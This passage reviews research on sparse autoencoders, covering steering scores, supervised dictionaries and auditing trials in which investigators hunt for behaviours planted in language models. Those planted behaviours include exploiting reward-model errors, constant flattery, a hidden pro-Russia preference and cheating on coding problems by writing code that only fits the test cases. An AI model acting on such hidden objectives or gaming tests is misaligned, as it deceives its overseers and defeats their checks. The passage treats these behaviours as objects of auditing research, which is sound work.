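### Interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs

One practical use of a feature is steering, which means adding the feature's direction to a model's activations to change the output. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, asked whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of five variants, six sparsity levels and three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B).

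No people rated the features. SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark for SAEs, supplied an automated interpretability score instead. The steering score came from AxBench, another 2025 benchmark. The steered model follows ordinary instructions while a feature pushes it towards a concept such as cake. A language model then rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($C$), following the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$), and the score is the harmonic mean:

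$$\text{steering score}=\frac{3}{\frac1C+\frac1I+\frac1F}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. Any rating of 0 makes the whole score 0, as when an answer is fluent and about cake but doesn't follow the instruction.

Across the 90 SAEs, Kendall's τ between the automated interpretability score and the steering score was 0.298 (95% interval 0.159 to 0.419). Leaving ties aside, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, against 50% if there were no association. Sparsity may explain part of this, since sparser SAEs could do better on both scores. Among SAEs with similar sparsity, τ averaged only 0.165, and its interval included zero. τ was 0.54 for SAEs with about 50 active features per token and −0.22 for those with about 520. An automated interpretability score is therefore weak evidence of how well an SAE works for steering, and possibly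 no evidence for the less sparse SAEs.

Many features barely affect the output, so Wang and colleagues also tried selecting those with larger effects. They amplified each feature, measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed, and kept the features that changed it most. The average steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 for Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 for Qwen and from 0.142 to 0.289 for Gemma 2 9B, all still low given the maximum score of 2.

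After the selection, τ was −0.069 (interval −0.202 to 0.067). Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the most effective features. But this τ compares interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the final steering score. Suppose one SAE has an interpretability score of 0.9 and selection raises its steering score from 0.20 to 0.40, a gain of 100%. Another has an interpretability score of 0.8 and goes from 0.10 to 0.25, a gain of 150%. The more interpretable SAE steers better both before and after selection but has the smaller gain. The result shows that interpretability doesn't predict which SAEs benefit most from selection. To find out whether it predicts how well the selected features steer, Wang and colleagues would need to compare it with the final scores.

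### Supervised dictionaries as a reference

A steering score of 0.3 means little unless we know what a good dictionary could achieve. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a reference for one task by naming the relevant concepts in advance. GPT-2 Small has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The supervised dictionary has a direction for every value of every attribute, for example

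$$u_{\text{Mary}}=\mathbb{E}[a\mid\text{recipient is Mary}]-\mathbb{E}[a]$$

where $a$ is the activation vector and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over sentences. If the average activation is (1.0, 1.0) for all sentences and (1.5, 0.8) for those with Mary as the recipient, her direction is (0.5, −0.2). If John's direction is (−0.3, 0.2), changing the recipient from John to Mary means adding the difference, (0.8, −0.4). The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same word as when the researchers insert the activation from a real sentence about Mary.

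To make the same edit with an SAE, they removed one entry and added another. In one version of the test they chose the entries that brought the activation closest to its target, and in the other they chose those whose activity best matched the two names. They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because replacing all of it would work even if the SAE had not separated the recipient's name from the other attributes.

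In the 2024 version of the paper, the SAEs had interpretable features for the task but gave less control over the model than the supervised dictionary. Makelov and colleagues (2025) added newer SAE variants for the final version. Standard SAEs were still markedly worse than the supervised dictionary, but gated and especially TopK SAEs were competitive with it, particularly when the researchers ignored what the entries stood for. These SAEs had an advantage because they were trained only on sentences from the task, and the TopK version had exactly three active entries, matching the number of attributes. Standard SAEs trained on general text, which are closer to those in most rating studies, did even worse than standard SAEs trained on the task.

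An SAE whose decoder kept its random starting directions also did significantly worse than a trained SAE on the control test, although a partly random dictionary can nearly match a trained one on automated interpretability.

A supervised dictionary contains only concepts that the researchers thought of. An SAE might have one entry for John at the start of a sentence and another for John after "and", and an edit that changes only one of them could fail even if both are useful. But letting the edits change more entries improved the standard SAEs only marginally, so this splitting probably isn't the main reason they did badly.

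### Known and unknown concepts

*Position* discusses two larger sets of negative results from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the original activations, even when training data were scarce or some labels were wrong. In AxBench, four simpler methods beat the SAE at detecting 500 concepts. Prompting and fine-tuning also steered the model better than SAE features did. According to *Position*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded to this research by announcing that it would give SAEs a lower priority.

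*Position* offers explanations that don't depend on feature quality. An SAE computes its code from the activation vector, so the code can't contain information that the vector lacks, and it usually contains less. In the film example, the SAE rebuilt (1.2, 1.7) as (1.2, 1.6), so a classifier that needed the missing 0.1 would do worse with the SAE. Prompting is hard to beat at steering because developers train language models to follow instructions. A method can lose at both classification and steering even if people describe its features correctly.

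*Position* argues that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Someone who wants to detect basketball players already has the concept, but someone who wants to know which headlines attract clicks has to find it, and an SAE supplies thousands of candidates to test. The answer may be a familiar concept such as surprise, as long as the researcher couldn't have named it beforehand. This distinction fits the results *Position* discusses, but one of its two main positive examples comes from work led by one of its own authors. A stricter test would be to search for something that another team has hidden.

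### Searching for planted behaviours

In an auditing trial, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They invented 52 such errors, including a preference for chocolate in recipes, and taught the model about them through made-up documents. Four human teams then investigated. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model knew about the errors.

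| Team | Access | Result | Elapsed hours | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Found the objective | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Found the objective | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, training data, no SAEs | Found the objective | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Failed | Over 14 | Over 70 |

The trial doesn't show that SAEs decided which teams succeeded. Team 3 succeeded without them, and Team 4 also lacked the weights and the training data. The time of 1.5 hours is also less impressive than it looks, because the organisers had planned only one SAE team and split it after one member found the answer in that time. Marks and colleagues add that searching the training data by meaning, a simpler method, could have reproduced this solution, although they found other uses of SAEs that outperformed such a search. When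 AI agents later played the same game, interpretability tools and search by meaning were key to winning, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

In a much larger trial, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an SAE tool provided little benefit for any type of target model. The targets were 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a further model to write varied texts for the target to continue.

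One exception was a target that was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator discovered this in 8 of 16 runs with SAEs, compared with 1 of 16 without. But Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and the investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 runs with each of three other tools.

The SAE tool kept only the positions in a text where another language model judged that the active features shared a theme. Human raters look for a similar kind of coherence, but it wasn't enough to make the features useful. In some runs, the investigator had a relevant feature and didn't follow it up. For example, one target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fits only the test cases. The SAE showed features for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A human programmer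 or a more capable model might have done better with the same clue.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, set a narrower task, predicting whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They ran every edit, so they knew the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 made the predictions from a transcript, with or without a tool that reads the model's activations. The tools were an SAE and two methods that describe activations in words. None of the tools improved the predictions, and this held for two target models and three families of predictor. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already clear from the transcript, but almost never included a claim that one caused the other.

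Neither of these studies tested attention maps or gradient attributions, and no successful human team used them to reach its answer. The omission matters most in the study of prompt edits, because gradient attributions are meant to show which parts of an input the output depends on. The auditing trials provide no basis for ranking the three methods, and most of their evidence about SAEs comes from language models, rather than people, using the tools.

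### Telling a bad rating from a bad benchmark

Human understanding may be valuable even if it improves no benchmark score. Someone who learns that the film classifier treats "not good" as a unit has learned something true about it, even though running the classifier gives its answers faster. Benchmarks can also miss practical value. Karvonen and colleagues point out that developers often use these tools to investigate a model's internal states, such as whether it represented its own code as concealing misbehaviour. Developers have no simple experiment that would settle this, and the behaviours in Karvonen and colleagues' own test were mostly simpler. They still consider the tools valuable, but they don't find the negative result encouraging, and they would treat causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive.

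Under this defence, researchers don't have to show that a description helps with a task, but the description still has to be correct. The evidence that it is correct has to come from an intervention that changes the output as the description predicts, not from a high rating.

When highly rated features fail to help, either the ratings or the benchmark may be flawed. Suppose investigators find a planted fault in 35% of runs without tools and in 36% with cards describing highly rated SAE features. The experimenter can test the cards by switching off the features and checking whether the outputs change as described. To test the benchmark, the experimenter can give another group of investigators reference cards in the same format, written by the person who planted the fault. If success rises to 90% with the reference cards, the benchmark can measure the benefit of a correct description. If it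 stays at 37%, either understanding doesn't help with the task or the investigators can't use it.

| Outputs change as the SAE cards describe | Reference cards raise success | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | People gave high ratings to wrong descriptions |
| Yes | No | The benchmark misses correct descriptions |
| Yes | Yes | The SAE cards are correct but don't help with this fault |
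| No | No | The ratings and the benchmark are both unreliable |

The reference cards should describe relevant features without naming the fault, or the investigators will only have to copy the answer. If switching off a feature doesn't have the expected effect, the description may be wrong, or another feature may be doing the same job. Switching off related features together would show which explanation is right.
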